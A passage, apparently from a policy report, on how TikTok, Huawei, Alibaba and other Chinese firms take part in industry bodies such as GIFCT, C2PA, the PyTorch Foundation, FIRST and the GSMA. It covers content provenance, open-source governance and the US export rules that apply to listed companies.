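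In its own account of the benefits, TikTok emphasised practical support for its safety teams, information about new threats and improvements to its policies, but did not mention hashes. A TikTok executive also mentioned "intelligence-sharing" in a statement for GIFCT's annual report. It is therefore fairly clear that TikTok joined the conversations among members, but less clear whether it had begun adding hashes or checking uploads against them.

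Those conversations are becoming more important. In 2025 a group of investigators from member companies drafted a non-disclosure agreement for sharing "signals" other than hashes, and GIFCT expected members to adopt it in 2026. The aim is to track extremists who move between platforms, which cannot be done with the hash of a single video. Such exchanges could reveal much more about users and investigations than the hash database does, so members would have more reason to worry about a government's influence over one of them. TikTok's part in these exchanges will therefore be better evidence of how far other members trust it than its admission was.

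TikTok's influence over GIFCT could also grow. GIFCT (2026) reported in November that it had 44 members and was opening another elected seat on its board. If it fills all three elected seats, non-founding companies will hold half of the board's six seats. TikTok could vote on all three and run for one itself.

Membership has not ended criticism of TikTok. *TikTok and the mainstreaming of the True Crime Community*, published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in November 2026, reported that violent material from an online subculture had reached a wider audience since its users moved from Tumblr to TikTok, and that linked attacks had risen sharply over the same period. ISD is a research group that studies extremism and has contributed to GIFCT's working groups. This timing does not prove that TikTok caused the attacks, but the finding does show the limits of hash-sharing. Hashes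 help find copies of known material, but fans of past killers can keep making new videos that match nothing in a database.

Lantern, a second closed exchange, accepted TikTok in September 2026. MediaPost's *TikTok Joins Child-Harm Protection Platform Lantern* (2026) describes it as a programme through which platforms share signals about accounts and behaviour that break their child safety rules. Hutchinson's *TikTok commits to expanded child protection initiatives* (2026) reports the same move, along with a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American charity, and a $2 million donation. Information about suspicious accounts is more revealing than a fingerprint of a known video. But two TikTok companies existed by then, and if the American joint venture joined, the case is weak evidence of trust in Chinese firms.

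### How Content Credentials work

C2PA's work raises fewer problems of trust, because anyone can read its standard and members do not have to exchange secrets. The standard lets a camera, an editing program or an AI image generator attach a signed record to a file. Suppose that someone uses an AI generator to make a picture of a flood:

1. **Recording.** The generator writes a short statement that AI created the picture, along with details such as the time and the program's name.
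2. **Binding.** It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture and puts it in the record, so that the record fits only this file.
3. **Signing.** It signs the record with a private key. A digital certificate connects the key to the company that runs the generator.
4. **Reading.** When the user uploads the picture, the platform checks the signature and certificate, computes the hash again and compares the two hashes. If everything matches, the platform can label the picture as AI-generated.

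The hash here has the opposite purpose to the perceptual hashes that companies use to find terrorist videos. It must change when the picture changes, because it is there to reveal alterations. What a platform can learn therefore depends on what has happened to the file:

| What happens after signing | What the platform finds | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A valid signature and a matching hash | The signer recorded the picture as AI-generated |
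| Someone edits it in a program that supports the standard | A new signed record that refers to the old one | How the picture began and what the editor recorded |
| Someone edits it in another program, which keeps the old record | A hash that does not match | The file has changed since signing |
| Someone takes a screenshot, or an app deletes the metadata | No record | Nothing about how the picture was made |

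The last case is the main weakness. Many apps delete metadata when they compress files, and anyone who wants to deceive people can remove it too, so a picture without Content Credentials may be an ordinary photograph or an AI fake. A valid record shows who signed it and that the file has not changed, but the picture can still mislead, for example if a genuine photograph has a false caption.

Companies can reduce the problem by adding an invisible watermark. This is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata. Heavy editing may still damage it, and a platform needs the right detector to read it.

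### From C2PA member to steering committee

On 9 May 2024, TikTok joined C2PA and the Content Authenticity Initiative, a related, Adobe-led group that promotes C2PA's standard and offers free software for using it. TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) said the company would start reading Content Credentials on images and videos immediately and on audio soon afterwards. It said TikTok would also attach them to TikTok content in the following months, so that they stayed with a video after someone downloaded it.

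Both organisations were pleased to have TikTok. Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers* called it the first major social media platform to support the standard and noted its more than one billion users. C2PA already had software companies, camera makers and news organisations that could sign media, but the signatures had little effect if the apps where people saw the media ignored them. TikTok could make the standard visible to the public. GIFCT's members also stood to gain from TikTok's size, but C2PA, unlike GIFCT, did not have to entrust TikTok with anything confidential.

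TikTok had already required creators to label realistic AI-generated media for over a year, and more than 37 million creators had used its labelling tool since the previous autumn. It also labelled content made with its own AI effects. Content Credentials were meant to identify AI media made with other companies' tools when creators did not label it. TikTok acknowledged that the number of automatic labels might grow slowly at first, because it could read credentials only if other companies had attached them.

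The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok announced its seat on C2PA's steering committee on 10 July 2026, along with better spam detection and a guide to recognising AI-generated content. C2PA confirmed the appointment on 27 July, and its chair, Clement Wolf, said TikTok's early, large-scale use of the standard would help the committee. TikTok had been a general member for two years, so C2PA knew how it behaved before giving it more influence. GIFCT could have used BSR's suggested associate membership in much the same way.

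C2PA (2026) reported that TikTok had labelled more than three billion pieces of content as AI-generated. This total does not measure how well the labels work. It combines Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and labels added by creators, so it does not show how much the C2PA standard contributed. It also does not show how many AI-generated videos TikTok failed to label or how many genuine ones it labelled by mistake.

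A useful test would use videos whose origin the testers knew: 1,000 AI-generated videos with their credentials intact, the same 1,000 with the metadata removed, and 1,000 videos from ordinary cameras. If, to use invented numbers, TikTok labelled 950 of the first group, 200 of the second and 10 of the third, it would be good at reading credentials but poor at detecting AI-generated videos without them, and its false alarms would be fairly rare. The total of three billion could be the same whether TikTok did well or badly on such a test.

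TikTok's seat still matters for Chinese participation because steering members help decide how the standard develops, including what a record must contain and how platforms should treat it. But an open standard limits what any one company could gain by misusing its position, since outsiders can inspect the specification and other members would have to agree to a harmful change.

### Two voluntary agreements on synthetic media

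Before it joined C2PA, TikTok was among the first ten supporters of *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a framework the Partnership on AI published in February 2023. Other early supporters included Adobe, the BBC and OpenAI. The framework makes recommendations for companies that build synthetic media technology, people who create media with it, and platforms or publishers that distribute the results. TikTok is mainly a distributor, but it also builds AI effects for its users.

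Supporters of the framework agree to work with its recommendations and to contribute case studies of how they apply them. TikTok used its case study to explain its rules for labelling AI-generated content. The case study gives outsiders some account of TikTok's reasoning, but the company chose the subject and described its own performance. By supporting the framework, TikTok took on part of the work that Baidu might have done, but it did not become a partner as Baidu had been.

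The other agreement was the *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, which 20 companies, including TikTok, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. The accord covered realistic AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively imitate candidates or officials, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. Signatories promised, among other things, to develop ways of tracing the origin of media, look for deceptive material on their platforms, share what they learned and tell the public about their policies.

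The accord did not require companies to ban or remove deceptive material, and each commitment applied only where it was relevant to the company's services. It also had no body to check compliance and no penalties. A signatory could therefore keep its commitments while doing fairly little, so its signature is weak evidence of what voters saw.

TikTok's adoption of Content Credentials three months later fits the accord's promise to trace the origin of media, but it is hard to say how much the accord contributed, because TikTok was already labelling AI content and several other signatories were C2PA members. The accord is probably better evidence of TikTok's political acceptability to American companies than of any effect on elections. Several of the largest American technology companies signed a public promise with TikTok on voting, a sensitive subject, a few weeks before members of Congress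 introduced the bill that would force ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business. Signing gave TikTok no access to the other companies' private information, so including it was much easier than admitting a new member to GIFCT.

### ByteDance's own part

TikTok was the participant in all of these efforts, and most of the work concerned its role as a platform, such as removing terrorist videos, reading other companies' credentials or telling users that AI had made a clip. ByteDance has a different role as the developer of the Doubao chatbot, which is among the most popular in China, and the Seedance video generator, whose output can appear on any platform.

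TikTok's membership of C2PA does not by itself commit ByteDance to sign what those models produce. Credentials work best when the company that creates the media attaches them. If Seedance attached Content Credentials to every video, YouTube and Instagram could label those videos too. A Seedance video posted directly to another platform would have no credentials if only TikTok attached them.

Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required ByteDance and other companies to put visible labels on much AI-generated content and to record its origin in the file's metadata. The rules serve a similar purpose to Content Credentials but use a Chinese national standard. A developer that sells the same model in China and abroad may have to support both. ByteDance's engineers would have useful experience to offer C2PA on how the two could work together, and they could offer it indirectly through TikTok's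 seat.

ByteDance has no comparable route for its work on the dangers of frontier models. TikTok's safety staff deal with GIFCT about extremist videos, and its public policy team represents it on C2PA, but neither role involves assessing whether a ByteDance model could help someone build a weapon. A ByteDance researcher was in the group chat of a US government AI safety consortium, but apparently by mistake, since the company was not a member.

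ByteDance may prefer to join these bodies through TikTok because TikTok has Western staff, answers to Western regulators and needs the trust of Western users. ByteDance's AI laboratories have fewer such reasons to join. Western companies may also find TikTok easier to accept, since it can discuss a video or a label without discussing how ByteDance trains its models.

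## Chinese companies in open-source AI foundations

Chinese companies have more formal power in open-source foundations than in most of the safety bodies. A Huawei director chairs the board of LF AI & Data, and Alibaba Cloud, Cambricon and Huawei each have a vote on the board of the PyTorch Foundation. Huawei and Cambricon can take part despite being on the US government's Entity List, because the export rules mostly do not cover software that developers write in public. The clearest results so far are better software for Chinese chips and a set of voluntary principles for trustworthy AI. There is little evidence that this cooperation has made AI safer.

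### What a foundation controls

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Companies may hesitate to build on it if a competitor owns the project's name and employs most of its programmers, since the competitor could change the terms or lose interest. A foundation reduces this risk by holding the trademarks, setting rules for running the project and collecting money for shared costs such as staff and conferences. PyTorch began at Meta. In 2022 Meta passed it to the new PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit. Meta named six companies for the first board, all American: AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia.

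Under the foundation's charter, which is part of the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, the governing board approves the budget, elects officers and protects the trademarks. Each representative has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority, and meetings are private unless the board decides otherwise. The board may not change PyTorch's licence or its rules for contributing code. Its only power over the maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, is that four-fifths of the board can replace the lead maintainer.

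A Platinum member appoints one person to the board and one to the technical advisory council, which coordinates the foundation's projects and recommends how to divide resources among them. It must commit for two years. It must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which costs a company with 5,000 or more employees at least $20,000 a year. A company of Alibaba's size therefore commits at least:

2 × ($350,000 + $20,000) = $740,000

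Gold members such as Ant Group have no guaranteed seat. They nominate people, and the board chooses which candidates will represent the Gold members.

A company can also gain influence without paying anything. If its engineers write good code for several years, the maintainers come to rely on them and may promote some of them. A Platinum member without such engineers can vote on the budget but cannot make the maintainers accept its code. Paying can still bring a little technical influence, since the PyTorch Foundation lists leading a working group among the benefits of its more expensive memberships.

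The charter also makes it harder for competitors to keep a company out. The board may exclude a company only on reasonable grounds that it applies equally to everyone. GIFCT's board had much more freedom when it considered TikTok in 2023.

### Chinese members since 2018

Chinese companies were prominent in the Linux Foundation's AI work from the start. The Linux Foundation launched the LF Deep Learning Foundation in March 2018 (Linux Foundation, 2018), seven months before Baidu joined the Partnership on AI. Four of the ten founding members were Chinese: Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. Five more members joined soon afterwards, including the ride-hailing company DiDi.

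Two of the Chinese founders, Baidu and Tencent, promised to contribute their own software. Baidu's EDL shares a cluster of computers among several training jobs and keeps a job running when a machine fails. Tencent's Angel, developed with Peking University, trains very large models across many machines. By the time Ericsson joined, Angel had become one of the foundation's projects and Chinese companies held four of the nine board seats, according to the Linux Foundation.

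The organisation is now called LF AI & Data, and both ZTE and Huawei have supplied its chair. Its *Governing Board* lists eight people. The chair is Zhipeng Huang of Huawei. One member works for ZTE, another for Futurewei, Huawei's American research subsidiary, and the other five for Databricks, IBM, Nvidia and Red Hat. Baidu and Tencent no longer have anyone on the board, so Chinese influence there now comes mainly from telecoms companies rather than developers of leading models.

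Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 at its highest level, then called Premier. Fred Li, who runs a team of open-source developers at Huawei, took the company's board seat. In September 2026, Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon joined as Platinum members, and Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, became a Gold member. The foundation announced these three new members at a conference in Shanghai. The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members* treated the news as a sign of China's closer ties to the international AI industry.

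The new members gave mainly commercial reasons for joining. Alibaba Cloud cited its years of running PyTorch on many kinds of hardware, and Cambricon wanted PyTorch to work on more kinds of chips without extra effort from the user. By contrast, Alibaba had stopped entering MLCommons' inference tests by August 2024. A company that cannot buy the newest American chips has less reason to compete in speed tests, but it still needs software that runs well on the chips it has.

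The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to look after software and standards for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Its best-known project is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect a model to outside data and tools. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced Huawei and Lenovo as Gold members in February. Alibaba joined at the same level in August, when the foundation had 247 members, according to Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

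Chinese companies have much less power in the Agentic AI Foundation than in the PyTorch Foundation. Eight American founding members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, hold the Platinum memberships and have guaranteed board seats. The foundation's *Members* lists Platinum membership as unavailable to newcomers. The committee that reviews proposed projects also consists of one representative from each of the eight. They have these privileges because they arrived first rather than because of their nationality, since the American companies JPMorgan Chase and Red Hat are Gold members too.

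### How Huawei's chips gained PyTorch support

AI chips are hard to sell if they don't run PyTorch well, because so many developers use it. A PyTorch program is made up of general instructions, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and a component called the dispatcher sends each instruction to code written for the chip in use. PyTorch includes the code for ordinary processors and Nvidia's chips, and its maintainers accept a proposed change only after it passes tests on both.

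The PyTorch code for Huawei's Ascend chips is in a separate plug-in, TorchNPU. This used to cause several problems. A developer could change PyTorch and break the plug-in without noticing. Parts of PyTorch were written as if every computer had an Nvidia chip. Users also had to load the plug-in themselves in every program, a nuisance that a PyTorch article on integrating new hardware described.

PyTorch's developers dealt with these problems by making the software less dependent on any particular chip:

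1. They improved a reserved slot in the dispatcher, called PrivateUse1, to which any chip company can connect its own code.
2. They rewrote important parts of PyTorch so that a program can ask for whatever AI chip the computer has, without naming Nvidia's.
3. They made it possible for PyTorch to load a plug-in automatically.
4. They set up an Accelerator Integration Working Group to simplify the connection further and to run regular tests on chips whose code is outside PyTorch.

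Huawei says it helped start the PyTorch Accelerator Integration Working Group, which describes its goal as an "inclusive PyTorch hardware ecosystem". The group's guide for chip companies uses an imitation device as a worked example to show which code they must supply. PyTorch's *Accelerator Integration* (2025) dates the main improvements from version 2.1.

Ascend later became the first "additional platform" on PyTorch's installation page. *Installing on Ascend NPU* covers three Huawei processors. Users install PyTorch as usual, add TorchNPU with a second command, and take any problems to Huawei's support page. Ascend therefore still does not have the same standing as Nvidia's chips. Li said in September 2026 that Huawei was still working towards "native support", in which the PyTorch project would develop and release Ascend versions itself.

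The board does not manage the code, so Huawei's seat on it could not have produced this result. Huawei's engineers had to propose changes that the maintainers would accept, and the maintainers could more easily accept changes that helped every chip company than special treatment for Ascend. A rival can use the same slot in the dispatcher, according to PyTorch without altering PyTorch's own code or waiting for reviewers. Cambricon is now working on the same parts of the software.

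### Why companies on the Entity List can take part

This work is awkward for American policy because the export controls are partly meant to stop Huawei from building competitive AI hardware. Cambricon's membership raises the same difficulty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) placed ten Cambricon companies on the Entity List for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernisation. There is no sign that the US government has since removed Cambricon.

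A week after the US government added Huawei to its Entity List, the Linux Foundation (2019) explained why the company could stay in its projects. Because these projects publish their code as they write it, a Huawei engineer who reads or improves it receives nothing that the export regulations control. The foundation concluded that companies on the list could also attend meetings, take part in training and pay membership fees.

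Private board meetings need a further explanation, since nobody publishes what the members say. *The EAR and Open Source Software* (Linux Foundation, 2020) argues that meetings about business, events and marketing are outside the regulations because they do not involve controlled technology. This argument suits the PyTorch Foundation's structure well, because its private board deals with money and trademarks while programmers discuss the code mostly in public. The foundation has also described its technical council's meetings as open to anyone in the community.

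Standards are harder to fit into the rule because companies often exchange drafts and technical ideas before publishing anything. The US government made an exception for this work in July 2024. As Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* explains, participants may share unpublished technology with a listed company if three conditions hold:

- they share it as part of work on a standard;
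- it is not in one of the more tightly controlled categories;
- they have published the standard or intend to.

The exception should help the Agentic AI Foundation with MCP. It should also help C2PA, another Linux Foundation project, which has Huawei as a member. The government appears to accept that the exception covers discussions of security flaws in a standard. It would not cover an advanced chip design simply because someone mentioned the design at a standards meeting.

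These are the Linux Foundation's own interpretations, and it has an interest in keeping its Chinese members. But its view of published code closely follows the wording of the regulations, and it has held that view since 2019 without Huawei having to leave. When the US Commerce Department announced restrictions on WeChat and TikTok in 2020, the foundation similarly assured its members that they could still collaborate openly with Tencent and ByteDance.

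### Where the permission ends

The Linux Foundation's *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities* advises projects to hold technical discussions in public and to publish the outcome of any that begin privately, because the export-control exemption does not cover technical information that stays private. A company that builds a closed product on open-source code must also check the export rules for that product.

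Some Linux Foundation projects warn companies that use their software about security flaws before announcing them publicly, so that the companies can prepare. In 2019 the foundation considered these warnings lawful even with a listed company among its members, because the projects would publish the fix, typically within two weeks. It now suggests that projects consider publishing the whole exchange about a flaw once a fix is available.

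American financial sanctions are much stricter than the Entity List. Americans may do almost no business with the people and organisations on the US Treasury's SDN list. In October 2024, several Russian programmers lost their positions as official maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because of this list. The note accompanying the change mentioned only "various compliance requirements". Serge Semin, one of those removed, complained that nobody would tell him which requirements they were.

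James Bottomley (2024), another kernel developer, apologised and summarised the legal advice, which was that nobody could be a listed maintainer if their employer, or a company that owned it, was on the SDN list. Semin's employer was on the list. Bottomley hoped that the removals would satisfy the Treasury and that the project would not also have to delete code the Russians had already written. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports open-source projects, examined which sanctions could have required the removals and found that one of the most likely candidates did not fit.

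Another message on the same mailing list demanded that the project treat Huawei, one of the largest employers of kernel developers, the same way. But Huawei is on a different Treasury list, which restricts investment in its securities, not on the SDN list. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) stresses that being on the Entity List does not put a company under Treasury sanctions, and that sanctions can apply even to published code. It also says that the Treasury has not given clear guidance on open-source work, so parts of the comparison below are uncertain.

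| Activity | Company on the Entity List | Company on the SDN list |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an unrequested repair for a general fault | Allowed | Generally allowed, if the project does not discuss it with the sender |
| Improves published code together with American programmers | Allowed | Probably a prohibited service |
| Contributes code that makes its own chip work | Allowed if published | Probably prohibited |
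| Pays fees and sits on a foundation's board | Allowed | Almost certainly prohibited |
| Receives controlled technology that nobody will publish | Needs a licence | Almost certainly prohibited |

In the Linux Foundation's example of a forbidden chip contribution, a sanctioned company supplies the code that lets its processor run a project's software. Huawei's work on Ascend closely resembles this. If the Treasury added Huawei to the SDN list, Huawei would probably have to give up its board seats and stop working with American maintainers almost immediately. Publishing the code has been enough to satisfy the export rules, but it would not allow this collaboration to continue under an SDN listing.

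### Safety work with Chinese contributors

The best-documented safety project is a set of principles that LF AI & Data published in 2021. *LF AI & Data Announces Principles for Trusted AI* (Roy, 2021) describes more than a year of work by an eight-person group that included Jeff Cao of Tencent. The group compared guidelines from companies, governments and professional bodies and settled on eight principles: reproducibility, robustness, equitability, privacy, explainability, accountability, transparency and security. Cao also chaired the committee for Asia, with chairs from IBM and Orange for North America and Europe.

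An employee of a leading Chinese technology company therefore helped write a safety document on equal terms with Western colleagues. No employee of such a company is known to have done the same for AILuminate. But the principles are very general. For example, one requires that AI "function robustly throughout its life cycle" without defining a test that a system could fail. The foundation invited its projects to adopt the principles but did not make them mandatory.

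The committee had planned to strengthen the principles by awarding a badge or certificate to open-source projects that met its guidelines, which would have given developers a reason to change their software. There is no sign that the badge was ever introduced. LF AI & Data's *Trusted AI* still describes it as a future direction, although the committee ceased to exist under that name in February 2024. Its members moved to a group on responsible AI, and LF AI & Data's *GAC Responsible AI Workstream* lists people from Tencent and Futurewei among them.

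In 2020 IBM donated tools to LF AI & Data that detect unfair bias in models, explain their decisions and test their resistance to attack. Developers can use these tools to find faults in real systems, so they are more likely than the principles to improve safety. However, IBM is an American company, and it is unclear how much Chinese programmers have added to the tools.

The PyTorch Foundation's projects include Safetensors, a safer file format for models. The Linux Foundation counts 250 Chinese organisations as contributors across all the projects combined, so the figure does not show whether any Chinese company improved Safetensors. At the Shanghai conference, Ant Group staff explained how to combine existing tools into a sealed environment for AI agents, which can limit the damage if an agent runs harmful code. The talk alone does not show whether anyone has adopted this method.

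Better evidence should be fairly easy to collect, because open-source projects keep public records of who changed the code and when. A researcher could identify the fixes for serious security flaws in PyTorch and Safetensors, find out where each author worked, and count how many fixes came from Chinese companies. Checking how many users installed the fixed versions would give some idea of the benefit.

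## Chinese firms in the global associations of other industries

Chinese companies belong to the main international associations for mobile telecoms, nuclear power, airlines and made-to-order DNA. Some of these associations inspect their members far more closely than any AI body does. Their experience shows that Western companies can cooperate on safety with Chinese ones, including state-owned companies and companies on the Entity List. But Huawei's treatment in 2019 suggests a limit. Bodies that publish standards or research restored its rights within two weeks, but a forum for confidential warnings about cyberattacks suspended it and has apparently never readmitted it.

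### Huawei's suspensions in 2019

The US government's listing of Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates took effect on 16 May 2019. Associations with American staff or members then had to decide whether a meeting, an email or a draft article could count as an illegal export. Several restricted Huawei before seeking clarification.

IEEE, an engineers' society incorporated in New York, publishes many of the leading journals in computing and electronics. On 22 May 2019, it issued guidance barring Huawei employees from editing or reviewing papers (IEEE, 2019). The China Computer Federation, a society of Chinese computer scientists, replied that it would suspend all dealings with IEEE, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. IEEE lifted the restriction 11 days after imposing it. By then the US government had told it that export controls did not apply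 to its publishing, according to South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* (2019). IEEE said it had only wanted to protect its volunteers and members. People who break the export rules can go to prison.

IEEE's revised statement, much like the Linux Foundation's advice, distinguished open or purely administrative work from private technical exchanges. Employees of listed companies could edit and review papers, speak at public conferences and vote in leadership meetings.

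IEEE did not give the same assurance about private conversations, and advised members to ask their own lawyers. It also warned that the export rules might cover technical information sent to a colleague's IEEE email address if the colleague worked for a listed company.

Three bodies behind common consumer technologies reversed their restrictions on Huawei even faster. The Wi-Fi Alliance restricted Huawei in late May and listed it as a member again by 29 May, according to Android Authority's *HUAWEI pushed out of Wi-Fi Alliance* (2019). The alliance gave no public explanation at the time. The SD Association, which manages the memory card standard, also removed Huawei from its member list and then reinstated it. In Android Authority's *HUAWEI was reinstated in the SD Association* (2019), a Huawei representative said that the association had never cancelled the membership, only temporarily modified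 it to comply with the US order. The Star's *Huawei's membership with SD, WiFi and Bluetooth alliances restored* (2019) reports that the Bluetooth body restored Huawei's membership too.

| Body | What members mainly share | Restricted Huawei | Restored its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Published research and standards | 22 May 2019 | 2 June 2019 |
| Wi-Fi Alliance | A standard and product certification | Late May 2019 | By 29 May 2019 |
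| SD Association | A standard | Late May 2019 | By 29 May 2019 |
| Bluetooth body | A standard | May 2019 | By 30 May 2019 |
| FIRST | Warnings about cyberattacks | September 2019 | No reliable sign that it has |

### The exception: FIRST

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) connects teams that respond to cyberattacks on companies and governments. It had more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries by January 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Of all the bodies that restricted Huawei, FIRST does the work that most resembles the Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange. Neither body's members can avoid the export rules by publishing their warnings.

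FIRST suspended Huawei in September 2019, four months after the listing. It said it regretted the suspension and would work with Huawei and the US authorities on a solution (Udemans, 2019). It also argued that security teams should be able to cooperate despite government sanctions, because internet security depends on it. Huawei lost access to members' threat information and to a shared platform for analysing malicious software, according to Android Authority's *HUAWEI suspended from global cyber-security forum, so what does this mean?* (2019). Users of Huawei's equipment, many of them outside China, were arguably the most exposed, though nobody seems to have measured whether they suffered more attacks as a result.

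The best evidence of Huawei's later membership status is a directory of security teams kept by TF-CSIRT, a European network of such teams. Its entry for Huawei's team reads "No Member since 02 Sep 2019" under FIRST, and a version at Trusted Introducer, the service that runs the directory, still read the same after an update in August 2026. Two other pages suggest that Huawei is a member. Huawei states that its team joined FIRST in 2010 and does not mention a suspension, while Ransomware.live's *22 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, an automated list from July 2026, includes Huawei among FIRST's teams. The directory is stronger evidence because it gives an exact date and somebody has updated the entry. But the automated list also includes Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese camera makers on the Entity List. If it is right about them, being on the Entity List no longer automatically excludes a company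 from FIRST, and Huawei's absence needs another explanation.

Huawei has looked for other partners. It was a candidate for accreditation by TF-CSIRT in 2020 and 2023, but TF-CSIRT turned it down both times without giving a public reason. Since January 2021, Huawei has been a full member of a network of response teams from African and Islamic countries. A company that loses its place in one warning system may therefore join another, and warnings would then pass between the two only through personal contacts, if at all.

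### How the US rules on standards work changed

The US government spent five years repairing the effect of the Huawei listing on standards bodies. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) recounts most of the history:

1. **May 2019.** A temporary licence let American companies work with Huawei on standards for 5G, the latest generation of mobile networks. The bureau removed this provision in August, saying that existing rules were sufficient.
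2. **June 2020.** A new rule let companies release low-level technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates while developing a standard. It did not apply to any other listed company.
3. **September 2022.** The bureau extended the permission to every company on the Entity List, and added low-level software and some encryption technology.
4. **July 2024.** It took many such exchanges out of the export regulations altogether, as Hogan Lovells (2024) explains, so that companies no longer needed to rely on an exception to a licence requirement.

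The bureau received 22 relevant comments on the 2020 rule, 18 of them from associations and industry organisations. All generally supported the rule, but most said it left the American companies it was meant to help unsure what they could do in a body that included listed companies other than Huawei. Companies do not always know who else is in a working group, and some had responded to the uncertainty by taking part less.

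The government made these changes to protect American influence. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the 2020 rule would keep American companies in standards work despite Huawei's "pervasive participation". In 2022 the bureau called any obstacle to U.S. influence in these forums a threat to national security. The concern was that if American engineers stayed away, Chinese engineers would write the standards without them. The same reasoning could apply to AI, and the bureau asked for comments on whether the 2022 permission was broad enough in that field.

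Even the 2024 version of the permission depends on publication, as Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024) notes. The 2022 rule defined a standard broadly, as a document of voluntary rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. The Frontier Model Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks would arguably qualify, so a listed Chinese company could probably help draft one. But the jailbreaks themselves would not qualify, because the forum's members do not intend to publish them.

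Legal permission also gives companies little protection from political criticism. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, wrote to Huawei's subsidiary Futurewei, describing the two companies' separate memberships in Linux Foundation projects as part of an alarming "pattern of institutional influence". The same month, the NFC Forum (2025), which oversees the technology behind contactless payments, announced that Huawei had joined at its sponsor level and taken a board seat. Standards bodies evidently still want Huawei as a member, but American companies that participate alongside it may have to justify doing so to Congress.

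### Expulsion, partial membership and relocation

Some associations went further than the law required. The Security Industry Association, an American trade group for makers of cameras and alarms, expelled Dahua in 2021 under its code of ethics. Dahua was one of the 28 organisations in the Xinjiang listing of October 2019. It complained to the trade magazine SDM that the association had accepted its dues for three years without suggesting the listing was a problem. The decision was therefore based on what the association believed Dahua had done, so neither a licence nor a published standard would have changed it.

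ONVIF, which sets a standard that lets cameras from different manufacturers work together, restricted Dahua and Hikvision without expelling them. In a discussion that Clavo (2021) began on IPVM, a website about the surveillance industry, IPVM's John Honovich wrote that the two companies could remain members but could not have new products certified or join in work that was not public. This is only a forum comment, but Honovich pointed to ONVIF's product database, which showed no new entries from either company for over a year. A membership list alone can therefore overstate how much a Chinese company is allowed to do, as it can at MLCommons.

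The RISC-V Foundation manages a free instruction set, the basic commands that a processor understands, which companies can use to design chips without paying Arm or Intel. Alibaba and Huawei have both held the foundation's highest level of membership. In 2019 it announced that it would move from Delaware to Switzerland, and it completed the move in 2020 under the name RISC-V International. Its leaders said that no US restriction had affected its work so far, but that members around the world worried about future ones.

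Moving the RISC-V association's office mainly reassured Chinese and other foreign members that the US government could not easily take control of the association. The export rules mostly did not cover the instruction set in either country, because it was already public. American members remain subject to American law wherever the association has its office, and in 2023 several members of Congress called for limits on what Americans could contribute to RISC-V. If the Frontier Model Forum moved to Geneva, it would still have the same six American members and the same legal difficulties with unpublished material.

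### Mobile telecoms: the same test for every supplier

Chinese companies are more deeply involved in mobile telecoms than in any other field described here. The GSMA, a London-based association of network operators and their suppliers, has had all three of China's large state-owned operators on its board. Mobile World Live reported that TikTok also joined, hoping to contribute to work on delivering video over 5G. The technical standards come from 3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards organisations, one of them Chinese. Companies join through a regional organisation and then debate proposals in working groups, where Huawei has been among the largest contributors. 3GPP was able to keep Huawei as a participant throughout 2019 because it publishes its meeting documents.

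Several Western governments meanwhile feared that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy on foreign networks or disrupt them. The GSMA and 3GPP responded to concerns about equipment security in general with the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which, as the GSMA describes it, audits suppliers and tests their products against a common baseline. The procedure has two main parts:

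- **Process audit.** An independent auditor examines how the supplier designs, builds and maintains its products. The auditor might check, for instance, whether engineers review every change to the code and how quickly they repair reported flaws.
- **Product evaluation.** A test laboratory checks a particular version of a product against 3GPP's security specifications. One test might be whether the equipment blocks someone who keeps guessing passwords.

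In August 2020 the GSMA (2020) announced that Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and ZTE had all passed the process audit. All four went through the same audit, although Western governments trusted Ericsson and Nokia and many of them did not trust Huawei and ZTE. None of the companies had to show its code to the others, because the auditors worked for neither side and the GSMA publishes only summaries. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS)* promotes the arrangement to suppliers partly on the grounds that one audit can replace separate tests for many customers.

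A supplier that fails or refuses the audit is left out of the public table of results, which may cost it sales to operators that look there, but it is not fined. The GSMA moves results to an archive after two years, so a supplier has to repeat the audit to stay in the table. The results show which companies conform to the baseline, but not how often attackers break into their equipment, and there is no good public evidence that the scheme has made networks safer.

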